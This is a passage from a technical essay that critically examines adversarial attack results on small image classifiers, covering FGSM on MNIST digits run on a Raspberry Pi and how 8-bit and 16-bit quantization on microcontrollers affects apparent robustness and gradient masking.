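| 0.31 | 79 | 67.9% |
| 0.35 | 89 | 67.6% |
| 0.4 | 102 | 67.6% |

Shah and colleagues call the last column "efficacy" and do not say which pictures they count. The clean accuracy is so high that the definition makes little difference. At ε = 0.31, the three usual definitions of the success rate give an adversarial accuracy between 31.4% and 32.1%.

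### Reading the curve

Each picture has a threshold, the smallest ε at which the attack flips its label. For the made-up classifier with 784 weights, the threshold was 0.255. If pictures stay flipped above their thresholds, the curve shows the share of pictures with thresholds below each ε, and its rise between two values of ε is the share with thresholds between them. For example, 8.2% of the digits flipped between 0.08 and 0.1.

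Errors rise slowly at first because few digits lie close to a decision boundary. Each extra 0.01 of ε makes the network misclassify another 0.9% of the digits between 0.01 and 0.03, 2.4% between 0.03 and 0.08, and 4.1% between 0.08 and 0.1. Part of the initial 2.5% may not be due to the attack, since the network gets 0.7% of unaltered digits wrong.

The table has no values between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.31, so the curve's shape there is uncertain. If the pace of 4.1% continued, the curve would reach its final height at an ε of about 0.21 and then stay flat. If the pace dropped to 2.1%, it would keep rising until 0.31. This gap, the largest in the table, therefore covers the part of the curve where most of the labels flip. Gaps like this are a good reason to measure the whole curve, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats as the main tool for evaluating robustness.

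After 0.31 the curve stops rising, with about a third of the digits still labelled correctly. It is very unlikely that the network has learned those digits so well that no perturbation of this size can change their labels.

### Why the curve stops at 68%

Raising ε, the most an attacker may change each pixel, cannot reduce the share of digits that *some* permitted perturbation can flip, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller ε is still allowed at a larger one. The share that FGSM flipped nevertheless fell slightly, from 67.9% at ε = 0.31 to 67.6% at ε = 0.35, so at 0.35 it missed some perturbations that it had found at 0.31.

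*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives checks for robustness tests based on this kind of reasoning, and four of them apply here.

- The success rate should rise with the permitted change. If it ever falls, the attack is probably flawed.
- With a large enough change, accuracy should drop to the level of random guessing, and the curve should extend until the attack succeeds on every picture.
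- An attack with many steps should do better than an attack with one.
- FGSM should never be the only attack. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it to demonstrate that networks are close to linear, and never meant it as a strong test.

The Raspberry Pi curve fails the first check and does not extend as far as the second requires. The other two checks would need a second attack, which Shah and colleagues did not run.

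The second check uses the known limit on accuracy at ε = 0.5. With that cap, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn any picture into the same solid grey. No classifier can tell identical pictures apart, so its accuracy cannot exceed guessing, which is about 10% for ten digits. A cap of 0.4 allows nearly the same effect, because the attacker can darken white ink to 0.6 and lighten the black background to 0.4, leaving a fifth of the original contrast. Under FGSM with the 0.4 cap, the network was still right about a third of the time.

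A one-step attack can get stuck like this in at least two ways. One is overshooting, since FGSM never corrects its direction. A "5" might cross into the region for "3" at ε = 0.1 and come out on the other side at 0.35, where the network classifies it as a "5" again. It would then count as flipped at the smaller value and as correct at the larger one. As a simple fix, Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each picture by the most successful attack tried on it. A digit that flips at 0.1 would then also count as flipped at every larger ε, so the curve could no longer fall.

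The other possibility is that the attack left some digits unchanged. When a network is so certain of a digit that the score of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, some implementations of the loss return a gradient of zero, and FGSM then leaves the picture unchanged at any value of ε. Such digits would produce a flat end, and the figures at 0.35 and 0.4 are identical. Shah and colleagues report nothing about the gradients, so this is a guess. Anyone with the network could test it by counting the perturbations that are zero everywhere, or by computing the gradient from the logits instead of the scores.

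None of this undermines Shah and colleagues' main claim that the network is vulnerable, since a weak attack that flips 67.9% of the labels is enough to show that. But the result doesn't show that the remaining 32% are protected. The checks also have limits. Carlini and colleagues wrote them for people who propose defences, and they warn that an ineffective defence can pass every item on their list.

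Stronger attacks can also stop improving as the cap on the perturbation grows. In *SDM* (2026), the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack levelled off at 89.03%, the figure at both of the two largest caps, against a defended network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reached 99.96% against the same kind of network. A test using only the first attack would have suggested that the network could defend about 11% of the pictures, when APGD could defeat it on nearly all of them.

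### Other digit networks at the same attack strength

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), an official tutorial for the neural network framework PyTorch, uses FGSM to attack a small convolutional network on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. Accuracy falls as follows:

| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 96.1% | 87.4% | 71.1% | 48.6% | 27.2% | 14.1% |

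The values are evenly spaced, so the shape of the curve is easier to see than on the Pi. Accuracy falls by 3 percentage points in the first step, 22 in the steepest, from 0.15 to 0.2, and 13 in the last. It is still falling at the end, but more slowly. Inkawhich writes that accuracy reaches the level of guessing between 0.25 and 0.3, although the printed 14.1% is still somewhat above that level.

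The tutorial network looks more robust than the Bosch network on the Pi at ε = 0.1, but less robust at about 0.3. At 0.1 it gets 12.6% of the digits wrong, about half of the 24.5% that FGSM flipped on the Pi. At 0.3 it gets 85.9% wrong, compared with 67.9% for the Bosch network at 0.31. A test at a single ε would have ranked the two networks without showing that the order depends on ε.

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, Mandal (2023) ran both FGSM and PGD against VGG-16, a much larger network, before testing a defence. With the figure from Mądry and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, this gives four ordinary digit networks attacked with FGSM at almost the same ε.

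| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 99.2% | 6.4% | |
| Inkawhich | 0.3 | 99.1% | 14.1% | |
| Shah and colleagues, on the Pi | 0.31 | 99.3% | about 32% | |
| Mandal, VGG-16 | 0.3 | 99.0% (FGSM run), 99.2% (PGD run) | 72.7% | 1.2% |

The four networks have nearly the same accuracy on clean digits. Under FGSM, their accuracy ranges from 6.4% to 72.7%, and VGG-16 seems to be by far the most robust, but PGD reduces its accuracy to 1.2%. Even at ε = 0.1, VGG-16's accuracy is 17.2% under PGD, compared with 91.0% under FGSM. High accuracy under FGSM can therefore mean that the attack's single step fails on that particular network. The same failure, on a smaller scale, may well explain why a third of the digits were still classified correctly on the Pi.

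Mandal's ε may be on a slightly different scale from the others. The FGSM runs go up to ε = 1.5, and accuracy was 5.31% at 1.0 and 5.23% at 1.5. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and Mandal had clipped them, both settings would have produced the same images and the same accuracy. The scale was probably wider, or the pixels weren't clipped. But the gap between FGSM and PGD is far too large for this to explain, unless Mandal prepared the images differently for each attack.

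Running PGD does not settle the matter by itself either. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits, Mandal's PGD reduced accuracy to 29.6% at ε = 0.1 and only to 29.3% at ε = 0.3. This plateau is as suspicious as the one on the Pi.

In *Testing the limits*, Zarras et al. (2025) give a clearer example of a multi-step attack that was too weak. They attacked five MNIST networks with both methods and recorded how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy by.

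| Network | Lost under FGSM | Lost under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 68 | 33 |
| LeNet, an early convolutional network | 11 | 1 |
| Simple convolutional | 84 | 86 |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 | 3 |
| VGG11 | 4 | 15 |

PGD did less damage than FGSM to three of the five networks. That should almost never happen when both attacks have the same cap on perturbation size and PGD takes enough steps, so the first explanation to consider is that PGD used too few steps, steps that were too short, or a tighter cap. Zarras et al. instead credit LeNet's resistance to its convolution and pooling layers, and suggest that its simplicity kept it from overfitting. They may be right, but LeNet's 1-point loss of accuracy under PGD is poor evidence of resistance when it lost 11 points under FGSM, the simpler attack.

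A digit network can withstand attacks of this size. Mądry and colleagues measured more than 89% accuracy for an adversarially trained network against the strongest attacks they tried. Training against FGSM alone helps as little with digits as it did with CIFAR-10 pictures. In *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018), a network trained this way kept 94.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.2 but only 6.1% under 20 PGD steps of 0.01.

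### How visible is a change of 79 grey levels?

Shah and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible and "invisible to the human eye". This is fair for the smallest perturbations in their table, where a change of two or three grey levels is hard to see and flips 2.5% of the labels. But the result they highlight, 67.9% of labels flipped, is at ε = 0.31, where a pixel can change by 79 levels out of 255. Parts of a black background turn dark grey, and white strokes lose up to a third of their brightness.

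Inkawhich printed attacked digits at each ε and judged that the noise starts to become evident at 0.15 and is "quite evident" at 0.3. By that judgement, 0.1 is the largest change in Shah and colleagues' table that might go unnoticed, and it flips 24.5% of the labels. That is well below two thirds, but still a serious failure for a network that is otherwise right 99.3% of the time.

People can read the digits in Inkawhich's pictures even at an ε of 0.3, so the network's wrong labels still count as errors. MNIST is unusual in this respect because a black-and-white digit keeps its shape even when it loses a lot of contrast. Carlini and colleagues say that people can often still read a digit under noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures completely unrecognisable. An ε that suits digits is therefore far too large for photographs.

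### Which digit turns into which

The curve shows how often the network is wrong, but not which digits it misclassifies or what it takes them for. A confusion matrix shows both, with a row for each true digit and a column for each label the network assigns. Each attacked picture adds one to the cell where its true digit and new label meet. Digits that keep their correct label fall on the diagonal, so the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of pictures is the adversarial accuracy. Each row shows which labels a digit receives, and the off-diagonal cells in a column add up to the number of times the network wrongly gives that label.

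Shah and colleagues show some digits with their wrong labels but do not count them. Inkawhich's tutorial prints the first five successful attacks at each of six values of ε, from 0.05 to 0.3. It goes through the test digits in random order, so these 30 examples are a small sample that was not hand-picked. They are sorted below by original and resulting class.

| Original class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
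|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | | 1 | | | | | | 1 | | 2 |
| 1 | | – | | 1 | | | 1 | | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | | | – | 1 | | | | | 1 | | 2 |
| 3 | | | 1 | – | | 2 | | 1 | | | 4 |
| 4 | | | | | – | | 1 | | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | | | | 2 | | – | 1 | | 1 | | 4 |
| 6 | | | | | | 1 | – | | | | 1 |
| 7 | | | 1 | | | | | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | | | 1 | 1 | | | | | – | | 2 |
| 9 | | | | | 1 | 2 | | | | – | 3 |
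| Total | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 30 |

The diagonal is empty because the sample contains only successful attacks. A person would expect some of the pairs, such as 3 and 5, which change into each other four times, and 4 into 9, which occurs twice. Other pairs look odd, such as 1 into 8. The table is also lopsided, since five of the 30 digits were originally a 1 but no digit turned into a 1.

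The most common wrong label is 8, and it becomes more common as the attack gets stronger. It accounts for 2 of the 20 flips at ε = 0.2 or below and 5 of the 10 flips above that. Perhaps the network tends to classify a picture as 8 when grey noise covers it. Ten pictures are far too few to establish this, and a full test set would put about a thousand pictures in each row.

Average accuracy doesn't show any of this. The 32% accuracy that remained on the Pi could mean that the network gets 32% of the images of each digit right. If the digits are equally common, it could also mean that the network gets 95% right for three digits and 5% for the other seven. Which wrong label the network outputs can matter too. If a device reads a gas meter, misreading a first digit of 1 as 9 costs the customer much more than misreading it as 3. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware detectors,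 where the attacker needs malicious programs to pass as harmless and may have no interest in the opposite error. In such a case, a single cell of the table can matter more than the average.

### What the Raspberry Pi changed

The published numbers show no difference between the Raspberry Pi and the workstation. On both machines, the attack flipped 67.9% of the labels at ε = 0.31, and clean accuracy was 99.3%. Shah and colleagues plot the workstation's results at other values of ε without printing the numbers, so readers can compare the attack's results on digits exactly only at ε = 0.31.

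The paper concludes that the type of hardware and the size of the model have minimal impact on vulnerability, but its experiment is too narrow to support this. A Raspberry Pi does not need a quantized model, and the paper never mentions converting the weights to integers. The file sizes suggest that they were not converted. The network shrank from 4.66 MB in the training format to 1.53 MB in TensorFlow Lite, roughly a third. The training format normally stores the state of the training algorithm along with the weights, which for the popular algorithm Adam means two extra numbers per weight. Dropping these would cut the file to a third without changing the weights. Converting the weights to 8 bits would have cut it to a quarter at most, or to about a twelfth if the original file included the extra numbers. The two machines therefore most likely ran the same full-precision model, so the agreement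 between their results does not show whether quantization affects vulnerability.

Shah and colleagues also tested an ESP32, a microcontroller with 520 kB of memory, which is much closer to the constrained end of edge hardware. The network in this test classified motion sensor readings, not images, into three gestures (ring, wing and slope), with a clean accuracy of 92.4%. Attack success ranged from 12.2% at ε = 0.01 to 95.8% at ε = 0.9, and the last figure was again the same as on the workstation. The curves for gestures and digits cannot be compared point by point, because ε for sensor readings is not a number of grey levels. The network also gets 7.6% of the unaltered recordings wrong, and "efficacy" may include them, so the definition of success matters more here.

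The logits on a Raspberry Pi can differ slightly from those on a workstation, even when both run the same weights in the same number format. A network adds up thousands of products, and runtimes and processors group these additions differently. The grouping affects the sum because the computer rounds after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 3 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 3 gives 3.

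This difference doesn't affect the label of most pictures. Suppose it shifts the gap between the two highest logits by 0.00001, and that these gaps are spread evenly between −10 and 10, where a negative gap means a wrong label. Only the one in a million pictures with a gap within 0.00001 of zero could get a different label. In a test with 10,000 digits, the machines should therefore give the same labels.

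The calculation fails when an attack is designed to place its pictures next to the decision boundary. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021) tested such an attack in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*. They compared a PC with an Android phone on 3,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, using TensorFlow, PyTorch and the mobile version of each. They computed the adversarial examples on the PC, because the mobile frameworks did not provide gradients, and saved them as PNG files, which lose no data once the pixels are whole grey levels. Their attacks were FGSM, a ten-step version of it, and the Boundary Attack, a label-only attack whose pictures end up just beyond the decision boundary.

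For the two gradient attacks, the success rates on the phone and the PC were the same or very close. The clearest difference was for the Boundary Attack on MobileNetV2 in PyTorch, which had a 12.5% lower success rate on the phone. There was also a slight drop for InceptionV3 in TensorFlow. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati do not explain these differences, but tiny numerical differences can push images that sit right at a decision boundary back across it.

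Saving the pictures as PNGs had a larger effect than changing the device. Before saving, every picture from the Boundary Attack fooled the network by construction. PNG rounds each value to a whole grey level, and this rounding alone pushed many pictures back across the decision boundary and sharply reduced the success rate. An attack that stops just past the boundary therefore needs some margin if its pictures must still fool the network after being saved or run on a second runtime. FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full ε, usually leaves a larger margin.

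Eslami Abyane and Hemmati used only one phone because they assumed that robustness does not depend on the device as long as the library is the same. That may be right for processors that follow the same floating-point rules, but their experiment could not test it. The earlier work they cite on clean accuracy has mixed results. One comparison found that the same model had different accuracies on different platforms, while another found similar accuracies on phones and PCs.

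Their results also show that the digit curve is a poor guide to attacks on photographs. At ε = 0.005, FGSM fooled MobileNetV2 on the phone for 77% of the photographs, and the larger InceptionV3 for 55.8%. If that ε is on a scale from 0 to 1, it changes each pixel by little more than one grey level. Twice that change flipped 2.5% of the digits on the Pi.

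## What 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic changes in three microcontroller networks

Costa and Pinto tested the integer arithmetic that the Raspberry Pi experiment most likely left out. They trained three image classifiers at full precision, then converted each to 16-bit and 8-bit integers and ran ten attacks. Two researchers did this independently on identical ST Nucleo-L552ZE-Q microcontroller boards.

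The table gives clean accuracy. The first two tasks come from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very low-power devices.

| Task | Values per picture | Classes | 32-bit float | 16-bit integer | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ten kinds of object | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Visual Wake Words | 27,648 | person or no person | 91.3% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Coffee plants | about 150,000 | four diseases | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

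The conversion costs at most 0.8 percentage points, so on unaltered pictures a developer would hardly notice it.

Costa and Pinto tuned each attack to push the full-precision network's accuracy below chance, which is 10%, 50% and 25% for the three tasks. They then used the same settings on the integer networks. Several attacks missed that goal. One left the full-precision coffee network at 92.0% accuracy, so it is a weak test of the integer versions too. All the attacks were untargeted.

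### Attacks that need no gradient

Six of the ten attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, need an exact gradient. An exact gradient can't be computed in TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers because inputs, outputs and weights use different integer scales, even within one layer. Even an attacker who knows everything about the network must therefore create the adversarial images on a floating-point version and transfer them. Costa and Pinto ran these six attacks on the full-precision networks and tested the resulting images on the integer ones.

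The other four attacks work on an integer network directly. They differ in what the attacker has to see.

- ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) needs the class scores. It estimates slopes from pairs of queries and uses them in Carlini and Wagner's search.
- The Square Attack also needs the scores but estimates no slopes. It adds a random square patch, keeps the patch if the classifier's error rises, and stops at the first wrong label. One version limits L2 and another limits L∞.
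- The Boundary Attack, also used in the Android phone experiment, needs only the label. Its starting point is random noise that the network labels wrongly.
- GeoDA needs only the label too. It finds a point on the boundary, treats the boundary there as flat, estimates the direction at right angles to it, and moves the original that way until the label changes.

### When rounding removes a change and when it enlarges one

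Suppose a layer rounds its values to the nearest 0.1. A change from 0.52 to 0.54 then disappears, because both values become 0.5. But 0.56 becomes 0.6, so a change from 0.52 to 0.56 grows from 0.04 to 0.1.

Costa and Pinto conclude that quantization removes small perturbations and amplifies larger ones, but the starting value matters as much as the size of the perturbation. When values are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a change of only 0.02, from 0.54 to 0.56, becomes a change of 0.1. If the starting values are spread evenly, a change of 0.02 crosses a rounding threshold one time in five and becomes 0.1, so the average change after rounding is still 0.02.

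The conclusion holds much better for the pixels themselves. An unaltered picture contains only whole grey levels, so if the 8-bit network uses one integer per grey level, as is usual, every pixel value starts exactly on a step. Rounding then removes any change of less than half a level and turns any change of 0.6 of a level into a full one.

As Costa and Pinto allowed larger perturbations under PGD, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 and coffee networks fell smoothly at 32 bits, and the 16-bit curve overlapped the 32-bit one. At 8 bits, accuracy held until the perturbation passed a threshold and then fell in steps. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) reports that earlier researchers had already seen quantization both shrink and enlarge FGSM perturbations, depending on their size and on the number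 of bits.

Rounding also disrupts slope estimates. Suppose a value with a true slope of 1 is rounded to one decimal place, and the attacker raises and lowers it by h = 0.02. Around 0.52, the two probes are 0.50 and 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the estimated slope is zero. Around 0.54, the probes are 0.52 and 0.56, which round to 0.5 and 0.6, so the estimate is 0.1/0.04 = 2.5. A smaller h makes the overestimate worse. With h = 0.001 around 0.55, the estimate is 0.1/0.002 = 50. Researchers use the term gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them.

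### A network that looks robust until the attack comes from elsewhere

The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network provides the clearest evidence of gradient masking. The table shows accuracy under the attacks that need no gradient. For the last column, Costa and Pinto computed the adversarial examples on the full-precision network and transferred them.

| Attack | Full precision | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, transferred examples |
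|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, L2 | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square, L∞ | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

Under a direct Square L∞ attack, the 8-bit network keeps an accuracy of 82.3%. Examples generated on the full-precision network, using the same attack and the same limit on perturbation size, reduce this to 29.9%. The direct attack therefore missed a permitted perturbation for more than half of the test pictures. This is the opposite of the expected result, because an attack that queries the 8-bit network itself should do better than one that queries only the full-precision version.

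The perturbation cap was 0.015, or just under four grey levels. AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks, reduced the same 8-bit network to 9.8% accuracy with transferred examples and a cap of 0.004. The 82.3% figure therefore overstates the network's adversarial accuracy at 0.015, which is at most 9.8%.

The Square Attack uses no gradient, but it depends on the scores. If rounding hides a patch's effect on them, the attack discards the patch. It changed an average of 3,046 values per picture at full precision and 1,126 at 8 bits.

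ZOO did even worse, changing no pixel values at all on the 8-bit network. The network also rounds its output scores, and if 256 integers cover the range from 0 to 1, neighbouring scores are 0.004 apart. A small change to one pixel value will seldom move a score that far, so nearly every slope ZOO estimates is zero. However, the settings also weakened the attack. Costa and Pinto allowed ZOO ten iterations on this task, and it left even the full-precision network at 24.7% accuracy. Bernhard and colleagues used the original ZOO code on a different CIFAR-10 network and reduced accuracy to zero.

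At 16 bits, ZOO again lowers accuracy more by transfer (to 31.3%) than by direct attack (to 72.0%). The Square L∞ attack, however, is more effective directly, leaving 16.4% accuracy compared with 37.4% by transfer.

Costa and Pinto also found that 70.20% of the estimated slopes in the CIFAR-10 networks were exactly zero at full precision, 72.68% at 16 bits and 88.18% at 8 bits. An attacker can therefore use only 11.8% of the slopes at 8 bits, compared with 29.8% at full precision. The increase in zeros supports the masking explanation, but most slopes were already zero at full precision, so rounding to integers cannot be the only cause of the zeros.

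The label-only attacks, Boundary and GeoDA, show the opposite pattern to the score-based ones. They succeed when run directly on the 8-bit networks, because a changed label is visible however coarse the scores are, but their examples transfer poorly.

### Why examples need room to spare

This table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks on examples computed at full precision, sorted by the average L2 size of the perturbation.

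| Attack | L2 | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.08 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Boundary | 0.19 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| GeoDA | 0.77 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

In this experiment, DeepFool enlarged its minimal perturbations by only 0.8%, so an example with a perturbation of L2 size 0.08 lies about 0.0006 beyond the decision boundary. Rounding a single pixel value by half a grey level moves the image by 0.002, about three times as far. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, the perturbation would change each by a little over a third of a grey level, so rounding to 8 bits should restore many of them to their original values.

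The pixel grid of a 16-bit network is far too fine for that, yet the network still classifies 46.1% of DeepFool's images correctly, close to half of its clean accuracy of 88.2%. The conversion would produce this result if it shifted the decision boundary very slightly in no particular direction, leaving some examples on the right side and some on the wrong side. On Visual Wake Words the figure is 49.9%, again not far from half. The coffee network doesn't fit this pattern, as it classifies only 8.0% correctly.

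AutoAttack contains two versions of APGD (a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size), a refined relative of DeepFool, and the Square Attack. The APGD versions raise the loss as far as the permitted change allows instead of stopping at the decision boundary. The cap of 0.004 on that change is also almost exactly one grey level, so 8-bit rounding should leave a change of that size intact.

The table shows that the size of a perturbation does not by itself determine how well it transfers. The Boundary Attack's perturbations are slightly larger than AutoAttack's, but they leave the 8-bit network with 69.7% accuracy instead of 9.8%. GeoDA's are more than four times as large and hardly more effective. Both attacks produce pictures right at the full-precision network's decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to make them fail. Saving pictures as PNG files made the Boundary Attack fail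 in the same way on the Android phone.

Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack also searches for a small change, yet it transfers very well, probably because the search stopped before reaching the minimum and left the perturbations larger than necessary. Costa and Pinto ran it for only ten iterations, and its perturbations were larger than those from AutoAttack, which caused almost as many misclassifications.

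Bernhard and colleagues used a positive κ in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, so that the wrong class had to outscore the others by a margin. The examples transferred better between precisions, but the perturbations were larger. Transfer did not improve when one of the two networks was fully binarized, meaning its weights and activations could only be −1 or 1.

The choice of attack greatly affects test results here. A test that transfers only DeepFool examples would show 78.4% adversarial accuracy for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, eight times the figure under AutoAttack.

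### Are 8-bit networks harder to fool?

Costa and Pinto conclude that 8-bit networks are generally more robust because the average distance from a picture to the decision boundary grows as precision falls. Their main evidence is the size of the perturbations in direct attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's average L2 perturbation was 0.19 at 32 bits, 0.21 at 16 bits and 1.38 at 8 bits. On the coffee pictures, it was 7.15, 8.69 and 25.56.

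These are the distances at which the Boundary Attack found a boundary, and a nearer one may exist. AutoAttack's examples show that the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network does have nearer boundaries. They change each of a picture's 3,072 values by at most 0.004, which limits the L2 size of the change to 0.22, and they cut the network's accuracy from 87.5% to 9.8%. So for at least 77% of the pictures, the network has a boundary within 0.22, less than a sixth of the average distance that the Boundary Attack needed. The growth from 0.19 to 1.38 therefore mostly reflects how much harder the search became.

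Costa and Pinto also cite the DeepFool results, where accuracy rises as precision falls even though the perturbation stays the same. But DeepFool measured the distance to the full-precision network's boundary. Its examples fail at 8 bits because the 8-bit network's boundary is in a slightly different place or because rounding erased the perturbation, and neither means that the boundary has moved further away.

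On Visual Wake Words, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA did not lower accuracy at all, leaving the full-precision network at 91.3% and both integer networks at 91.0%. This reflects a failure of the two attacks rather than robustness, because AutoAttack cut the full-precision network's accuracy to 1.3% and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack cut it to 0.1%. The Boundary Attack changed the pictures by an average L2 distance of only 0.02, so it seems to have barely started. Perhaps the network gives all random noise the same label, which would leave the attack without a starting point for pictures of that class, but this could explain the failure for only one of the two classes.

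Under AutoAttack, the 8-bit networks keep slightly more accuracy than the full-precision ones: 9.8% against 7.1% on CIFAR-10, 2.2% against 1.3% on Visual Wake Words, and 9.5% against 6.0% on the coffee pictures. Even these small gaps overstate the 8-bit networks' robustness, because the attack optimised its examples for the full-precision networks.

Quantization gives some protection against an attacker who can only query the device. With 1,000 iterations, the direct Square L∞ attack mostly failed at 8 bits. An attacker who sees only labels may succeed but produces cruder images. On the 8-bit coffee network, the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.29, or 74 grey levels, under the Boundary Attack. The protection disappears once the attacker has the full-precision network or a good enough imitation of it.

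### A geometric argument for low precision

Costa and Pinto find support in a theoretical model by Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*. The model treats the space of pictures as a cube with n dimensions, one per pixel value, and assumes that training divides it into equal cells with flat faces. In two dimensions the cells would be triangles, and in three dimensions tetrahedra. The more bits the weights have, the smaller the cells can be. The model sets the edge of a cell to √n · 2^−q for weights of q bits. If the pictures are spread evenly inside the cells, the average distance to the nearest face is about the cell's volume divided by its surface area, which works out as

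average distance ≈ 1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2))

Even the Boundary Attack's inflated distances on CIFAR-10 grew only about sevenfold when the weights went from 16 to 8 bits. They would have grown 256-fold if each bit removed had doubled the distance.

The formula's absolute values are also far off. For MNIST digits with 784 pixels and 8-bit weights, it gives a distance of about one ten-millionth. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of 1.36 to change a digit's label on their full-precision network. Gorsline and colleagues present the model as a worst case and report that real networks generally do much better. The model's weakness is its assumption that training divides the input space as finely as the weights allow, since a network with finely spaced weights can still learn coarse decision boundaries.

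Another experiment, on MNIST, used a small network with 100 hidden neurons and weights rounded to between 1 and 10 bits during training. Beyond 10 bits the results hardly changed, although according to the formula each additional bit should halve the distance.

Under FGSM, networks with more bits were more accurate when the attack strength, ε, was below about 0.01, because higher precision can help a network separate similar digits. Above that level, accuracy was higher with fewer bits, and one-bit weights did best. Gorsline and colleagues call this crossover the critical attack strength.

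These results are not good evidence that low precision protects a network, because FGSM is not a good test. The paper uses no other attack, and it gives gradient masking as one possible reason why one type of network did particularly well. In its second experiment, which has two inputs and two classes arranged as interlocking spirals, FGSM overshot. As ε grew, accuracy fell to about zero and then rose again.

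### Can the gradients really be at right angles?

Costa and Pinto attribute poor transfer to what they call gradient misalignment, as well as to rounding. If the gradients of the integer and full-precision networks point in different directions, an attack computed on one network changes the image in the wrong direction for the other. Because the integer networks provide no exact gradient, Costa and Pinto first converted them back to floating point. They then measured alignment with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

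| Compared with full precision | CIFAR-10 | Visual Wake Words | Coffee plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 8-bit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The reported gradient similarities of 0.00 are hard to reconcile with AutoAttack's success. A small change along one network's gradient affects the other network's loss in proportion to the cosine between the two gradients. A cosine that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.005, so the change would have less than half a percent of the effect it would have if the gradients were aligned. Yet on Visual Wake Words, changes of one grey level computed at full precision cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 91.0% to 2.2%. AutoAttack transferred about equally well to all three 8-bit networks, whether the reported similarity was 0.00 or 0.99.

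Two possible explanations for the contradiction do not help much with the 16-bit networks. An average of zero can hide positive and negative values that cancel out, and two gradients that disagree at the original picture may agree a little further away. But a 16-bit integer has 65,536 possible values, so a network converted to 16 bits and back has almost the same weights as before and should have almost the same gradient, as the coffee network does. The 16-bit CIFAR-10 network even followed the full-precision curve under PGD over the whole range.

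A measurement error seems more likely than gradients that are actually at right angles. The conversion back to floating point could have gone wrong for two of the networks. Alternatively, many of the gradients may have been zero everywhere, in which case the cosine is undefined and software may report it as 0. Both explanations are guesses, but someone could check them using the code Costa and Pinto published.

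Gradient misalignment does fit one result, that DeepFool's examples transferred far better to the 16-bit coffee network, where the gradients agree, than to the other two. But those perturbations were also larger, which put the examples further past the decision boundary.

Costa and Pinto took the idea of misalignment from Bernhard and colleagues, who had also measured cosines close to zero. The earlier result is easier to believe because Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each precision instead of rounding one finished network, and separately trained networks can reach similar accuracy with quite different weights.

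### Networks with one to four bits

Bernhard and colleagues tested networks at well below 8 bits, down to a single bit. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and rounded only the weights in some networks and both weights and activations in others. The table shows the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks with both rounded. SPSA, in the last column, is an attack that, like ZOO, needs only scores, but its method of estimating the gradient is better suited to noisy functions.

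| Bits | Clean | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | ZOO | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 89% | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | 18% | 5% | 73% | 0% |
| 3 | 88% | 17% | 9% | 76% | 0% |
| 2 | 87% | 19% | 6% | 83% | 0% |
| 1 | 79% | 66% | 11% | 56% | 16% |

The 2-bit network misclassifies every picture attacked with SPSA, but a tester who used only ZOO would call it robust, because its accuracy under that attack is 83%.

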